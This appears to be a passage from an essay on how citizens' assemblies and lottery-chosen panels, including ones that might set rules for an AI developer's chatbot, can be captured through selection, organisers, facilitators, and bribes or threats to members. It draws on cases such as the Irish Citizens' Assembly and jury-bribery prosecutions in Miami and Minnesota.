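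Organisers prepare for dropouts by choosing alternates, either as a complete second panel or as extra members from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues wrote a program that uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas. In tests on real data, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods, with fewer alternates. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, try to choose the original panel so that it will still be representative after people leave.

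Assos and colleagues assume in their program that members drop out independently of each other. That is reasonable when members leave because of illness or childcare, but not if someone is scaring off the members on one side of a dispute.

Replacing members can also let in people who weren't randomly selected. In the winter of 2017–18, the Irish Citizens' Assembly needed 13 new members. A polling firm, RED C, was supposed to find them by knocking on doors in randomly chosen areas, but one of its recruiters found seven people by phone through friends and family. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *statement from the citizens assembly* (2018), all seven took part in a weekend of votes on how Ireland holds referendums before the secretariat discovered them in a random check. The chair excluded them from further meetings. The assembly decided by simple majority, and because she didn't know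 how the seven had voted, she could no longer tell what the majority view had been on four questions. The recorded majorities on two of these were 51% and 52%.

The Assembly treated the case as one recruiter's breach of the rules, not as an attempt to swing a vote. The case still gave activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations a reason to question whether the organisers had stacked the panel. The chair had avoided this risk a year earlier, during the discussions on abortion. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, she chose not to replace anyone who left after February 2017, because newcomers would have missed too much, and 95 members were due at the April meeting. Leaving seats empty keeps out irregular replacements, but it also lets departures change the balance of the panel.

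### What organisers can check

Organisers can check volunteers' ages and addresses against official documents. A volunteer can prove that she has a degree by showing the certificate, but she would find it much harder to prove that she has none. A quota for attitudes to AI may do the most to balance a panel on that subject, but it is also the easiest to cheat because nobody can verify an opinion.

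A public draw can show that nobody picked the members by hand. The organisers have a program produce a numbered list of, usually, 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas, and publish it without names. Each volunteer can count the panels that include her, and if she is on 80, her chance is 8%. The organisers then draw a three-digit number with lottery balls in front of an audience, and the panel with that number is chosen. This works less well with Maxentropy, because a short list reproduces its chances only approximately. For a pool of 1,000, even a list of 10,000 panels can shift somebody's chance by up to 2.5 percentage points. Under any selection rule, the draw can't reveal whether volunteers lied or whether a campaign filled the pool, because both happen before it.

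The Irish organisers also refused direct applications, phoned recruits to verify their details and had them confirm that they were not campaigning on any of the assembly's topics. Only the random check is known to have caught the seven irregular members.

### A worldwide panel on AI

An AI developer with users in most countries might want a panel drawn from the whole world, but there is no list of the world's population. The developer could draw from its list of users instead, but this would leave out everyone who avoids the product and give a person with several accounts several chances of being selected.

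Organisers can instead draw places first and then people within them. German organisers already do this on a small scale, because municipalities hold the contact details. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, describes how to draw from a limited number of cities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of selection. This still requires a list of residents in each city. Spada and Peixoto mention that organisers of a global citizens' assembly used satellite images to distribute invitations at random. That method works even where governments have almost no records of residents.

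Once the places are known, local recruiters have to find people there, which gives them the kind of freedom that the Irish recruiter misused. If each place supplies one member, a dishonest recruiter can fill only one seat, but a government can influence many more. On a panel of 100 that matches the world's population, India and China would have about 17 seats each. A state of that size that controlled who accepted invitations on its territory could come within a few seats of the 21 needed to block a four-fifths vote. Random checks would be hardest in countries where the state had this control, because inspectors would need the same government's permission to knock on doors.

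## Influence through the people who run a panel

Panel members depend on the people who run the panel to word the question, pick the experts, write the briefing, guide the discussion and often draft the text. A slant at any of these points influences all the members, so a fair lottery or a larger panel doesn't protect against it.

### Wording the question

Public authorities set the agenda for most panels. A commissioner that wants a particular outcome can convene panels only on subjects where it expects to like the answer, or word the question so that answers it dislikes are out of scope. For example, a developer could ask how long its chatbot should remember conversations, and the panel would not discuss whether the chatbot should remember them at all.

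Much of the politics of a citizens' assembly can happen before its first meeting, as it has in Ireland. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) begins its account with the Constitutional Convention, where politicians deliberated alongside citizens chosen by lot. An independent member of parliament then made an assembly on abortion a condition for supporting a minority government, and the organisers of that assembly left politicians out. Only the government can start an assembly in Ireland, and the present government has chosen not to. A ruling party can therefore keep a subject away from a panel without influencing any of its members.

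Some questions favour one kind of answer for good reason. From October 2019 to June 2020, the 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate worked on how France could reduce its greenhouse gas emissions, not whether it should. An elected government is entitled to have a goal and ask for help in reaching it. The wording would be capture only if an interested party had arranged it for its own ends.

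### Choosing the experts and writing the briefing

The French convention also led to a dispute over who controlled the members' information. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a public advisory body, organised the convention and published the names of its governance committee. One co-chair headed a think tank and the other headed the European Climate Foundation, and at least two of the committee's three climate experts belonged to CESE. The Citizens' Convention on Climate described the committee as independent of the government, and citizens drawn by lot also sat on it. The committee was responsible for strategy, scientific advice and organisation, which other countries more often divide among several bodies.

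According to Attac France's *Quelques critiques de la convention citoyenne sur le climat*, one of the convention's main faults was that this committee managed the members' information from day to day. Attac, a campaign group, preferred an older model, in which about ten people, including experts with opposing views, agree on the whole programme before the members arrive. In *Citizen's Climate Convention*, Terra Nova, the think tank led by one of the co-chairs, later proposed a law that would hold future commissioners and organisers to impartiality, transparency and a plurality of information.

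None of this shows that anyone captured the convention. The committee members' affiliations were public, and running a climate foundation is a qualification for the job as well as a reason for suspicion. But an attacker who won over a committee with these powers would have little need to approach anyone else.

In Ireland, the prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary of an assembly, although the OECD advises commissioners to have a separate, arm's-length team run the panel. Some scholars worry that the chairs shape the results by choosing the experts. Civil servants whom Saintraint and a colleague interviewed replied that the country already trusts them to run its core institutions. Hiring a firm instead would create a different dependence, because a firm that wants the next contract has a reason to please the commissioner.

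Members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly decided, as far as possible, what information they received and which experts they invited. This makes it harder for organisers to bias the selection of experts. But people new to a subject seldom know who its experts are, so they may still need someone to suggest names.

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what panels recommend, though he does not consider this harmful in itself. Members may defer to an expert's authority or adopt the expert's framing of the problem. These effects are strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the choice of experts is one-sided or hard to trace. A four-day panel on AI meets at least the first two conditions.

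In a 2015 experiment in Tanzania, researchers surveyed 2,001 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They showed some participants a half-hour video of arguments for and against various policies, and invited a random subset of the viewers to two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts. The video alone improved knowledge but had no detectable effect on policy opinions. Among those also invited to the event, support for selling gas abroad rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and support for handing out the revenue in cash fell by 0.29.

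Industry, civil society and politicians from all three major parties had approved the video's script, so the experiment does not show how much effect a slanted briefing would have. It also does not separate the effect of the experts from that of the discussion. It does suggest that checking the written material is not enough, because people may change their minds mostly at the event.

### Guiding the discussion

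*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports a 2007 experiment on 107 Yale students who didn't know they were taking part. The students had to choose whether the coursework for their politics class would be three short papers or one short paper and one long one. Spada and Vreeland divided them into 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as facilitator. The groups talked for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot, and the result was binding on the whole class.

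Some facilitators, picked at random, stayed neutral. Others supported one of the options by reading out three short, reasonable statements and by nodding or shaking their heads. Facilitators supporting short papers said that students would have prepared three topics for the exam, and those supporting the long paper said that students would have mastered one.

In the neutral groups, 17% voted for the long paper. Where the facilitator argued for it, its share was about 20 percentage points higher. The students then discussed their exams, and the popular option again lost about 20 points when facilitators argued for the unpopular one. Arguing for the short papers, which were already popular, raised their share by 14 points, but this estimate is shaky, partly because few students were left to win over. On a panel of 25, a shift of 20 points is five votes. A recommendation with 22 supporters would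 drop to 17 and fail under a four-fifths rule, which requires 20.

These were very small groups of young people, who may have taken the graduate students for experts. On the other hand, the facilitators complained that the script paralysed them. A real facilitator would also have days rather than minutes. Spada had watched facilitators at the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt people, shout at them and even threaten them.

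The experiment also tested a rule that nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. The rule raised the vote for the long paper by about 17 points in the first discussion, nearly as much as a partisan facilitator did, but made no clear difference in the second. An organiser who knew which side the rule would help could adopt it and justify it as fair.

Facilitators can have a large effect even when nobody tells them what to say. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied a nationwide discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa that expected oil revenue, in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006). The organisers selected facilitators at random from a group of civil society leaders and public officials. They assigned some facilitators to more than one group, which let the researchers compare groups that shared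 a facilitator with groups that did not. Differences between facilitators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

Opinions also moved towards the facilitators' own. Humphreys and colleagues did not record the facilitators' preferences until a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced the facilitators instead. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the facilitators would then have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

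The Tanzanian researchers looked for the same effect and did not find it. They recorded the facilitators' opinions beforehand, and about 370 participants then deliberated in 25 randomly assigned groups. A one-unit difference between facilitators' opinions was associated with an estimated 0.02-unit difference between their participants' answers afterwards. The margin of error makes an effect much above 0.07 units unlikely.

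The organisers trained and supervised the facilitators, did not ask the groups to agree on anything, and had participants give their final answers privately. The researchers expected these precautions to help but did not vary them, so nobody can say which mattered. The result is good evidence that honest facilitators can keep their opinions to themselves, but much weaker evidence about facilitators who intend to push, as those at Yale did. Most panels also cannot take all of these precautions, because their members must agree on a text.

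### Drafting the text

The French convention is an example of how the search for agreement can add to the organisers' influence. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), by researchers who observed the debates, describes sustained contact between the members and the steering board, and a large contribution from technical and legal experts. It also notes a strong emphasis on consensus, which left little room for dissent. Members who hear that the group is close to agreement may not want to delay it.

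Whoever turns a rough proposal into a finished sentence has to make choices the members never discussed. Suppose a panel agrees that chatbots should not manipulate people, and the drafter writes that they should not "deceive" them. The rule may then allow a chatbot to flatter lonely users into paying for a subscription. The Swiss panel edited its text on a screen everyone could see, which makes such a substitution easier to catch if someone is still paying attention on the fourth day.

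A facilitator who reports on a group's discussion can also exaggerate how much the group agreed with the facilitator. In Tanzania, researchers checked for this by comparing facilitators' reports with participants' private answers, and the two matched closely. A panel's organisers could run a similar check by polling members privately on the final wording and publishing the results.

### The permanent citizens' dialogue in Ostbelgien

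Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, set up a permanent citizens' dialogue in February 2019. Each of its panels has 25 to 50 members and makes recommendations by consensus or by a four-fifths vote. A separate citizens' council of 24 former panel members, drawn by lot, sets the question by a two-thirds majority and appoints the experts and the facilitator. A small secretariat of parliamentary civil servants handles the administration. Parliament must discuss the recommendations with the panel and give public reasons for any it rejects, so capturing this dialogue would be worth more than capturing most panels.

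Its designers divided the work among these bodies partly to prevent capture. From March to May 2023, a researcher interviewed 17 people to find out how well this works: two of the designers, four council members, ten panel members and an employee of the parliamentary administration. The study measured how vulnerable they thought the dialogue was to capture, and did not find a captured panel.

The interviews did reveal a gap between the design and the practice.

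| Task | Who is in charge on paper | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The council | The council often follows the secretariat |
| Choosing experts | The council | The secretariat draws up a list, which the council has always adopted |
| Choosing the facilitator | The council | The secretariat does most of the work |
| Following up on recommendations | The council | The secretariat does it, because the council asked it to |

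The council meets once a month, and its members get a small fee. Some of them found it overwhelming to make important decisions in an unfamiliar setting and were glad of the help. Nobody described a power grab, but one member said the council would find it very difficult to notice if the secretariat manipulated the choice of experts. The administration employee admitted feeling uncomfortable about how much subtle power it had, and was pleased that parliament was watching as well as the council.

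The secretariat often has trouble finding experts. It mostly invites people from Germany, who have no stake in Ostbelgien, and hopes that the facilitator will make up for any bias they bring. The only facilitator is a private consultant, so an attacker who influenced both the list of experts and the consultant would remove this check on bias.

That check has already failed once, apparently without anybody intending it. Panel members and academics who observed the meetings complained that an earlier facilitator steered the discussion too much. The secretariat called a meeting to hear all sides, and the facilitator was removed. The researcher takes this as evidence that several bodies watching each other can correct a problem, and it is the best evidence in the study. But the members and academics had seen what the facilitator did, and they could not have seen the secretariat leave a name off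 a list.

Most of the panel members had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt. They thought the facilitator who was replaced had been a bad match for the group. Journalists were unlikely to raise the possibility, because they covered the launch of the dialogue but have paid little attention to its discussions or recommendations since.

The interviewees were a convenience sample from one small region, where several said they trusted the politicians. Their accounts help show who really makes the decisions, but they cannot show how often those people abuse their position, in Ostbelgien or elsewhere.

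### Bagg's oversight juries

Organisers have less power over a panel's information if opposing parties bring their own witnesses, as they do in court. The political theorist Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, wants to use panels mainly for questions that can be handled this way. He argues that the more open-ended a task is, the more panel members depend on the people who prepare them.

Legislation is Bagg's main example of an open-ended task. A law on one subject uses up money and attention that other subjects need, so legislators have to judge many issues together. He thinks that even very gifted people would need years of training to do this independently. Members drawn by lot who served for years would form factions, build political careers, and lose much of what made them different from politicians. Members who served only briefly would rely more on the organisers' framing, as the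 political scientists Landa and Pevnick have argued. Organisers could make the task manageable by giving each group a single issue, but they would then set the priorities among issues themselves, out of public view.

Bagg compares these members to regulators who get their information from the industry they regulate and end up favouring that industry. He expects that interested parties would make extraordinary efforts to capture the facilitators of any legislature chosen by lot.

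His alternative is the citizen oversight jury, which would decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public's in one decision, such as approving a merger. An outside group could bring the case, or every decision above a certain size could go to a jury automatically. People drawn for a jury would have to serve, which avoids the problem of volunteers, and they would finish within days or a few weeks. Advocates for each side would supply most of the information, and the law would set the standard of proof in advance. A jury that found capture could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

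In this arrangement, the people who supply the information are openly partisan, so nobody can hide an interest behind a neutral role. Jurors still need somebody to keep order, but that person decides much less than the facilitator of a citizens' assembly does.

Bagg offers this as a proposal worth testing and supports it with reasoning and historical examples rather than trials of such juries. He considers bodies with legal power, not purely advisory panels. A panel that advises an AI developer is a less valuable target than a legislature, but its members depend on its organisers in the same way. Bagg's greatest worry about oversight juries is that another body able to block decisions would obstruct reform and protect the status quo.

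### Writing principles, or choosing between two rules

Suppose a developer asks 40 people to write the principles for its chatbot in four days. They have to learn how training turns a principle into behaviour, think of the situations in which people will use the chatbot, and decide what it should do when two principles conflict. There isn't time for all of this, so the organisers choose which subjects get an afternoon and which examples the members see. If the developer doesn't want a principle about the chatbot recommending the developer's own products, it can leave the subject off the programme instead of arguing against one. A member might still bring it up, but there would be no expert to ask and little time left.

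Now suppose the developer asks the same 40 people to choose between two rules for one situation, in which a user describes symptoms and asks what is wrong. Under the "answer" rule, the chatbot names the likely causes, while under the "refer" rule it names none and sends the user to a doctor. A patients' group argues for the first rule and a doctors' association for the second, and each can question the other's witnesses. The panel members can learn what they need in a day or two, and if one side exaggerates, the other has a reason to point it out.

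Most of the remaining discretion belongs to whoever picked the two rules. Suppose there were also a compromise rule, under which the chatbot names the likely causes but urges the user to see a doctor. Of the 40 members, 16 like the "answer" rule best, 14 the "refer" rule and 10 the compromise, which is everybody else's second choice. If the compromise isn't on the ballot and its 10 supporters split 6 to 4 in favor of the "answer" rule, that rule wins by 22 votes to 18. The compromise would have beaten the "answer" rule by 24 to 16 and the "refer" rule by 26 to 14. A developer that wanted the "answer" rule could therefore get it by keeping the compromise off the ballot, even if the hearing was fair.

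Bagg's juries would partly avoid this, because outsiders could bring the cases. A developer could likewise let outside groups propose rules to compete with its own, but those groups would need the means to argue for them. If a rule earns the developer a great deal and harms each user only slightly, the developer can pay for an excellent advocate, while the users may have none. Bagg mentions reimbursing successful challengers, which helps groups that can afford to wait for the money.

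Choosing between two rules also differs from his model because his jurors would apply an existing standard, whereas these 40 people have to decide what they think is right. A panel would match his model more closely if it were asked whether a developer had broken its own published principles for its own benefit, for instance by having its chatbot recommend the developer's products over better ones. A panel could only do this after somebody had written the principles.

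### The case for broader mandates

People who favour broader mandates can argue that if panels only judge cases, developers will go on writing the principles. Such panels may be hard to capture, but the developer already controls much of what an interested party would want from them. Members with a broad mandate can at least object to the question, ask for a missing option or add a subject that the commissioner would prefer to avoid.

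There is also evidence that members can think for themselves about complicated subjects. In the studies that Newig reviewed, participants consistently reinterpreted what experts told them and reached independent judgments when they had plenty of time, heard competing experts, had neutral facilitators and kept their autonomy. Bagg would answer that organisers decide whether a panel gets these conditions, so the conditions offer little protection against captured organisers. But outsiders can check some of them, such as the number of days and the names of the experts.

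Defenders might also accept a greater risk of manipulation in return for a greater reward, since a good set of principles affects far more conversations than a good ruling on one case. Bagg rejects this trade-off. People who tolerate risk may reasonably accept the risks that come from the transition to a new system, but he considers dependence on facilitators a permanent feature of open-ended tasks. This dependence also reduces the reward, because principles that the organisers have steered are worth less to the public.

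How much less depends on how far organisers can steer a panel, and the experiments gave conflicting results. If facilitators usually matter as much as they did in São Tomé and Príncipe, a panel that writes principles may largely reproduce the views of the people running it. If careful organisers can usually repeat the Tanzanian result, Bagg's objection is much weaker when organisers are honest, though not when they are corrupt. Both experiments dealt with how to spend a country's oil or gas money. People are probably surer of their views on that than on how a chatbot should behave, so facilitators may have more room to influence a panel on AI.

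The Irish assemblies, which helped bring about marriage equality and legal abortion, do not settle whether panels should have broad mandates. Supporters can cite them as panels that handled large moral questions well, but Bagg suggests in a footnote that they succeeded because they acted more like oversight bodies, judging concrete proposals that others had put on the agenda.

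## Bribes, threats and rewards for panel members

Outsiders can approach a panel's members directly, with money, threats or the prospect of a later reward. The best-documented attempts involve juries. American courts summon people at random, and judges and lawyers then question them and remove some. The jurors who remain may decide whether someone spends decades in prison, so some defendants have a strong reason to buy a vote.

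### How often jurors take bribes

In 1995 the law professor Nancy King surveyed American judges about juror misconduct. The 562 judges who responded reported three cases of bribed jurors in more than 26,000 trials over three years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Mistrials Shed Light on a Cryptic Crime*. That is about one case per 8,700 trials.

Judges can report only the bribes they hear about, and both the juror and the briber have good reason to keep quiet. If judges hear of one bribe in ten, the true rate is one for every 870 trials, but nobody knows what share they hear about. King's average probably also includes many trials in which nobody had both the money and the motive to bribe anyone. *How Courts Care for Jurors in High Profile Cases* (U.S. Courts, 2020) reports that the New York crime boss John Gotti won acquittals in trials where prosecutors later proved jury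 tampering and witness intimidation. If a panel's recommendation could cost an AI company billions, King's average would be a poor guide to the risk.

### Three bribed jurors in Miami

Three jurors sold their votes in the federal trial of Salvador Magluta and Augusto Falcon, whom prosecutors accused of smuggling 75 tons of cocaine into the United States. The Miami jury acquitted both men in February 1996.

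Gloria Alba made her deal before she was on the jury. Her friend Raul Sarraff, who was in business with an associate of the defendants, found out that the court had written to tell her she might serve. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), he offered Alba and her husband $500,000 if she voted to acquit and another $500,000 if the whole jury did. Alba said he also offered her $10,000 for answering the summons and $10,000 for getting selected, according to the Miami Herald's *Five More People, Including Two Jurors, Charged In* (2003). During the trial, he asked her about the jury's mood.

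Miguel Moya, an airport ramp worker, took his bribe in the middle of the trial. One evening in January 1996 he went out after a phone call and came home two or three hours later with a paper bag full of cash. His former wife testified that he told her the money was for persuading the jury. He then recruited a third juror, Maria Penalver, who received about $20,000, and the other jurors chose him as their foreman.

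Media Awareness Project's *Mistrial Declared In Case Of Jury Foreman Accused Of Taking Bribe* reports that after three days of deliberation, the jurors told the judge they could not reach a verdict. A few hours later they acquitted both men. Moya and Penalver had argued hard for acquittal, while Alba, by her own account, sat quietly in a corner and voted not guilty. Both women believed the defendants were guilty. One corrupt juror could have prevented a conviction, but an acquittal required the nine honest jurors to agree, and nobody knows how many of them would have voted to acquit anyway.

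Moya's spending exposed him. His family had modest means but spent or deposited $330,000 in cash in the 27 months after the trial, according to Judge Carnes (2005) in *United States of America versus Salvador Magluta*. In July 1998 an undercover FBI agent posed as the defendants' messenger and recorded Moya admitting to the bribe. At his own first trial, Moya said the money came from drug deals in the 1980s, and the jury deadlocked.

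Before the second trial, investigators spent months matching phone numbers from old address books. DeFede's *The Riddle That Cracked the Case* describes how they connected Moya to one of Magluta's closest friends, who had gone to the same high school. Moya now said he had won the money gambling. The jury convicted him in less than two hours, and he received a 17½-year sentence. Prosecutors had accused him of taking nearly $500,000, but the exact sum never came out.

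Alba testified against Moya without mentioning her own bribe, and Penalver lied to investigators in three interviews. The FBI did not catch Alba until 2003, when Sarraff agreed to record their conversations. Penalver confessed three months later, and both women got five years. Magluta was already serving 205 years for money laundering, bribery and other crimes. An appeals court removed ten of those years in 2005 because the trial court should not have let the jury hear Moya's taped admission as evidence against Magluta. Falcon got 20 years for conspiring to launder drug money.

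Investigators needed seven years to find all three jurors, even with informants, phone records and undercover agents. If King had sent out her survey a year after this trial, the judge would probably have had no bribe to report.

### A vote for sale in Fort Lauderdale

In 1998 prosecutors uncovered another plot in nearby Fort Lauderdale. They alleged that two middlemen approached a man on trial for money laundering, apparently a stranger to them, and offered him a hung jury for $175,000. The middlemen had found a juror who would vote not guilty for $15,000, so they stood to keep $160,000.

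Media Awareness Project's *3 Charged In Alleged Jury-tampering Plot* describes a defendant who went straight to the judge about an alleged plot to tamper with his jury, and agreed to wear a microphone at his trial. Agents filmed the courtroom with cameras hidden in fake briefcases. The defendant turned his empty water glass upside down on the table, and a juror then took off her green jacket and folded it over her chair, which agents said was the signal that she had agreed. Police arrested her and two middlemen, and the judge declared a mistrial.

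Jurors sometimes solicit bribes. In 2011 a Miami juror told a defendant's brother that he could persuade other jurors to acquit for between $50,000 and $100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The brother went to the FBI the next day. An AI company that received such an offer from a panel member would also have good reason to report it, since a scandal could hurt it more than an unwelcome recommendation. But when someone agrees to pay a juror, the case is much less likely to become public.

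### A gift bag in Minnesota

In April 2024 seven people went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing more than $40 million from a federal programme meant to feed children during the pandemic. It was the first trial in a larger fraud case called Feeding Our Future. During the trial, three of the defendants and two accomplices tried to bribe a woman identified in court as Juror 52.

They chose her because she was the youngest juror, at 23, and because they believed she was the only person of colour on the jury. They found her address and details about her family online, watched her house and bought a GPS tracker for her car, according to the IRS's *Five indicted in Feeding Our Future jury bribery scheme* (2024).

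They also wrote her a script for persuading the other jurors, which FOX 9's *Feeding Our Future fraud* reproduces. In it, they told her to stand her ground and that "you alone can end this case." Some of the script appealed to her identity by claiming that the prosecution was prejudiced against immigrants. But much of it consisted of arguments an honest juror might have made: investigators had never visited the sites, witnesses had forgotten what happened, and the officials who approved the payments had not faced charges.

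The plotters' courier, Ladan Ali, falsely told them she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000. The men gave Ali $200,000, and she kept $80,000. On the evening before deliberations were due to start, she left the remaining $120,000 in a gift bag with the juror's father-in-law and promised more for an acquittal. One of the plotters filmed the delivery as proof for the others.

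The juror called the police as soon as she came home and found out about the bribe. The next day the judge ordered all seven defendants to hand over their phones and had them taken into custody. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 with attempting to bribe Minnesota juror with $120K* adds that the judge isolated the jury from outsiders and dismissed Juror 52 and another juror who had heard about the bribe. The remaining jurors convicted five defendants and acquitted two, one of whom had taken part in the plot.

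All five plotters later pleaded guilty. Ali was the last to be sentenced, on 20 November 2026 (MPR News, *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot*, 2026).

| Plotter | Role | Sentence for the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Abdiaziz Farah | Led the plot | 10 years, on top of 28 for fraud |
| Said Farah | Handed over the cash | 6½ years, after his acquittal for fraud |
| Abdimajid Nur | Recruited the courier | 5 years, on top of 10 for fraud |
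| Abdulkarim Farah | Drove the courier and filmed the delivery | 4 years and 9 months |
| Ladan Ali | Delivered the cash | 4 years |

The Minnesota plot relied on a stranger with a bag of cash, while in Miami the offers came through people the jurors knew. In Guam in 2018, two brothers asked a juror to become foreman and acquit regardless of the evidence. The juror already knew one of the brothers, who worked for the defence. A few cases can't establish a rule, but an approach through a friend is probably more persuasive and less likely to be reported to the police. A panel drawn from one county is more vulnerable to such approaches than one drawn from a whole country, because a local attacker is more likely to know somebody who knows a member.

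### Protections a panel could copy

The Minnesota plotters could find Juror 52 because the court had given the jurors' names to both sides, although not to the public. In some trials the judge withholds the names from both sides too. Gotti's last trial, in 1992, had an anonymous jury that stayed in a hotel throughout, and it convicted him on all 13 charges. A panel's organisers could keep members' names from the public and the commissioner until after the final vote. But the members would still know each other, and any of them could leak the names. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to spot irregular members like the seven in Ireland, so an independent auditor would have to check the list.

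Jury sequestration is harder for a panel to copy. After an armed group occupied a wildlife refuge in Oregon in 2016, the judge in the resulting trials let jurors sleep at home but kept them away from the public while the court was in session. A panel could do this for a weekend, but its members go back to their jobs and families between weekends.

Sequestration also does nothing about a member who has already taken a bribe. The Miami jury was sequestered for its deliberations, and all three bribed jurors were on it. Sequestration also gives more power to the people who look after the members. In Panama, court officials responsible for transporting jurors asked some of them to favour a particular person. Newsroom Panama's *16 former justice officials jailed after 8-year probe* reports prison sentences for ten jurors.

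Courts often have alternate jurors sit through the whole trial, so that it can continue if they have to dismiss someone. Many panels already have alternates in case members drop out, and the organisers could have them attend every session too. But Juror 52 lost her seat even though she did everything right. If a panel removed anyone who received an offer, an attacker could get rid of a hostile member by sending her an obvious bribe and waiting for her to report it. A panel should therefore normally keep members who report an offer, or replace them with people who have similar views.

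Judges tell jurors every day to report any attempt to influence them. Panels could easily do the same, and it works better the more seats an attacker needs. Suppose half the members would accept a bribe, the other half would report it, and a single report exposes the plot. An attacker who needs six members then succeeds with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If only half of those who refuse report the offer, the attacker's chance rises to 9%. Each member approached is then twice as likely to accept as to report, so the probability of getting six acceptances before the first report is (2/3)⁶.

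An attacker who works through friends might do much better. If nine in ten of the people he approaches accept and the tenth reports him, he would get six members 53% of the time. He would get 21, the number needed to block a four-fifths vote on a panel of 100, only 11% of the time.

Panels can also use a secret ballot. This is of little use when a jury has to be unanimous, because an acquittal reveals how every juror voted. Magluta's associates could therefore tell that Alba had voted as agreed. If a panel passes a recommendation by 21 secret votes to 4, a briber can't tell whether the member he paid was one of the 4. He can still offer a bonus that depends on the result, as Sarraff did with half of Alba's million, but he may then end up paying members who took the deal and voted the other way.

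When a jury can't agree, prosecutors can retry the case before a new jury. Similarly, a commissioner could convene a second panel if there was good evidence that someone had tampered with the first. An independent body should make that decision, because otherwise the commissioner could use a dubious report of bribery as an excuse to discard a result it disliked.

### Where the comparison with juries breaks down

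A panel has no judge who can seize phones or put suspects in custody, and no prosecutor with a reason to keep investigating for seven years. Paying a panel member for a vote may not be a crime, depending on the country and on whether a public body or a company convened the panel. Organisers can ban bribes in the members' contracts, but they can usually only remove a member who breaks the ban and ask for the fee back.

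Courts also have a much clearer idea of what counts as tampering. Giving a juror a news article that the judge has excluded is an offence, whereas panel members are usually free to read the news and discuss the subject with friends. If a lobbyist takes a member to dinner and makes an honest case for a rule, that may be ordinary persuasion. If he also gives her the script that the Minnesota plotters wrote, most of its arguments would be legal to use. Organisers could ask members to disclose any contact with interested parties, which would make it easier to notice if one company had approached half the panel.

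Bribes and threats are harder to police when the panel meets for several weeks, and harder still when it meets online. Someone off camera could tell a member what to say, and the facilitator might never know.

A recommendation that a developer is free to ignore is usually worth less to an attacker than a verdict is to a defendant. But blocking a recommendation can be worth more than hanging a jury, because a hung jury often only delays the case, while a blocked panel leaves the developer's old rule in force.

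Threats may also work better against a panel than against a jury, because jurors need the judge's permission to leave, while panel members can resign. An attacker gains by scaring an opponent into resigning, even if she would never change her vote. Threats can work on honest people who would refuse a bribe. On a worldwide panel, a government might be able to threaten a member just by reminding her that her parents still live in the country.

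### Members who never face re-election

Political theorists have long argued about whether choosing people by lot makes them harder to buy, and most have a legislature in mind. Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislators with people chosen by lot, and Arash Abizadeh would add a chamber chosen by lot alongside an elected one. Landa and Pevnick's *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* summarises the usual case for such proposals, which is that elected politicians depend on wealthy supporters to win and keep office, while people chosen by lot have no campaign to fund and owe nothing to donors. As a group, they also resemble the public, so they should have few interests that conflict with the public's.

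Guerrero adds that rich interest groups would find it hard to influence panel members before they are selected. These groups can persuade voters to like a candidate, but they can hardly use advertising to teach ordinary people the details of a law they may never have to write. Landa and Pevnick reply that advertising could still promote a broad ideology, which people would bring with them if they were selected.

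Their main objection is that interested parties can pay later. Suppose a trade association becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who helped it. Current legislators will notice, without anyone having to propose a deal that a prosecutor could prove. An elected politician seeking another term has to consider how voters would react to the favours, but a legislator chosen by lot will leave office whatever she does, so this may be her one chance to profit.

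Landa and Pevnick consider three ways to prevent bribery of panel members. Relying on members' sense of duty means asking them to turn down large rewards, even though one person's honesty does little to keep everyone else honest. Punishing members for bad decisions would discourage cautious people from serving, so the panel would no longer resemble the public. Forcing people to serve would solve that problem, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much. Members' resemblance to the public isn't enough protection either, because unlike the public they have votes to sell.

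Shorter terms would give lobbyists less time to build relationships with members. But newcomers would depend even more on officials and lobbyists for information, a weakness Bagg also sees in legislatures chosen by lot. Landa and Pevnick cite the philosopher Umbers on this point. Officials who dislike a decision can delay until its supporters have left. Longer terms reduce members' dependence on officials and lobbyists but make members more useful to special interests.

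By this reasoning, a panel that meets for four days is more at risk of capture by its organisers than by companies offering future jobs. A company would also find it hard to build a reputation for rewarding members of a panel that meets only once. A developer that convened a panel every year could do so more easily, for instance by inviting agreeable members to join a paid advisory board. Even if the developer had no corrupt intent, later members might conclude that agreeing with it leads to paid work. Organisers could guard against this by barring members from paid work for affected companies for a few years, which would probably deter few volunteers outside the industry.

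Landa and Pevnick compare legislators chosen by lot with elected ones and conclude that elections provide a check that a lottery lacks. Their argument has less force when the alternative to a panel is a company's executives writing its chatbot's rules, because those executives do not answer to voters either and already work for an interested party.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The jury cases give some support to each side. Jurors have no campaigns or political careers, yet three in one trial sold their votes, and Alba kept collecting payments for more than two years after the verdict. But Juror 52 turned down what the judge who sentenced the plotters called "life-changing money", according to MPR News' *After fraud acquittal, Feeding Our Future defendant gets 6 1/2 year sentence* (2026). Jurors who sell their votes also risk prison, which many panel members would not. No statistics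 on jury bribery include job offers made a year later with no mention of the vote.

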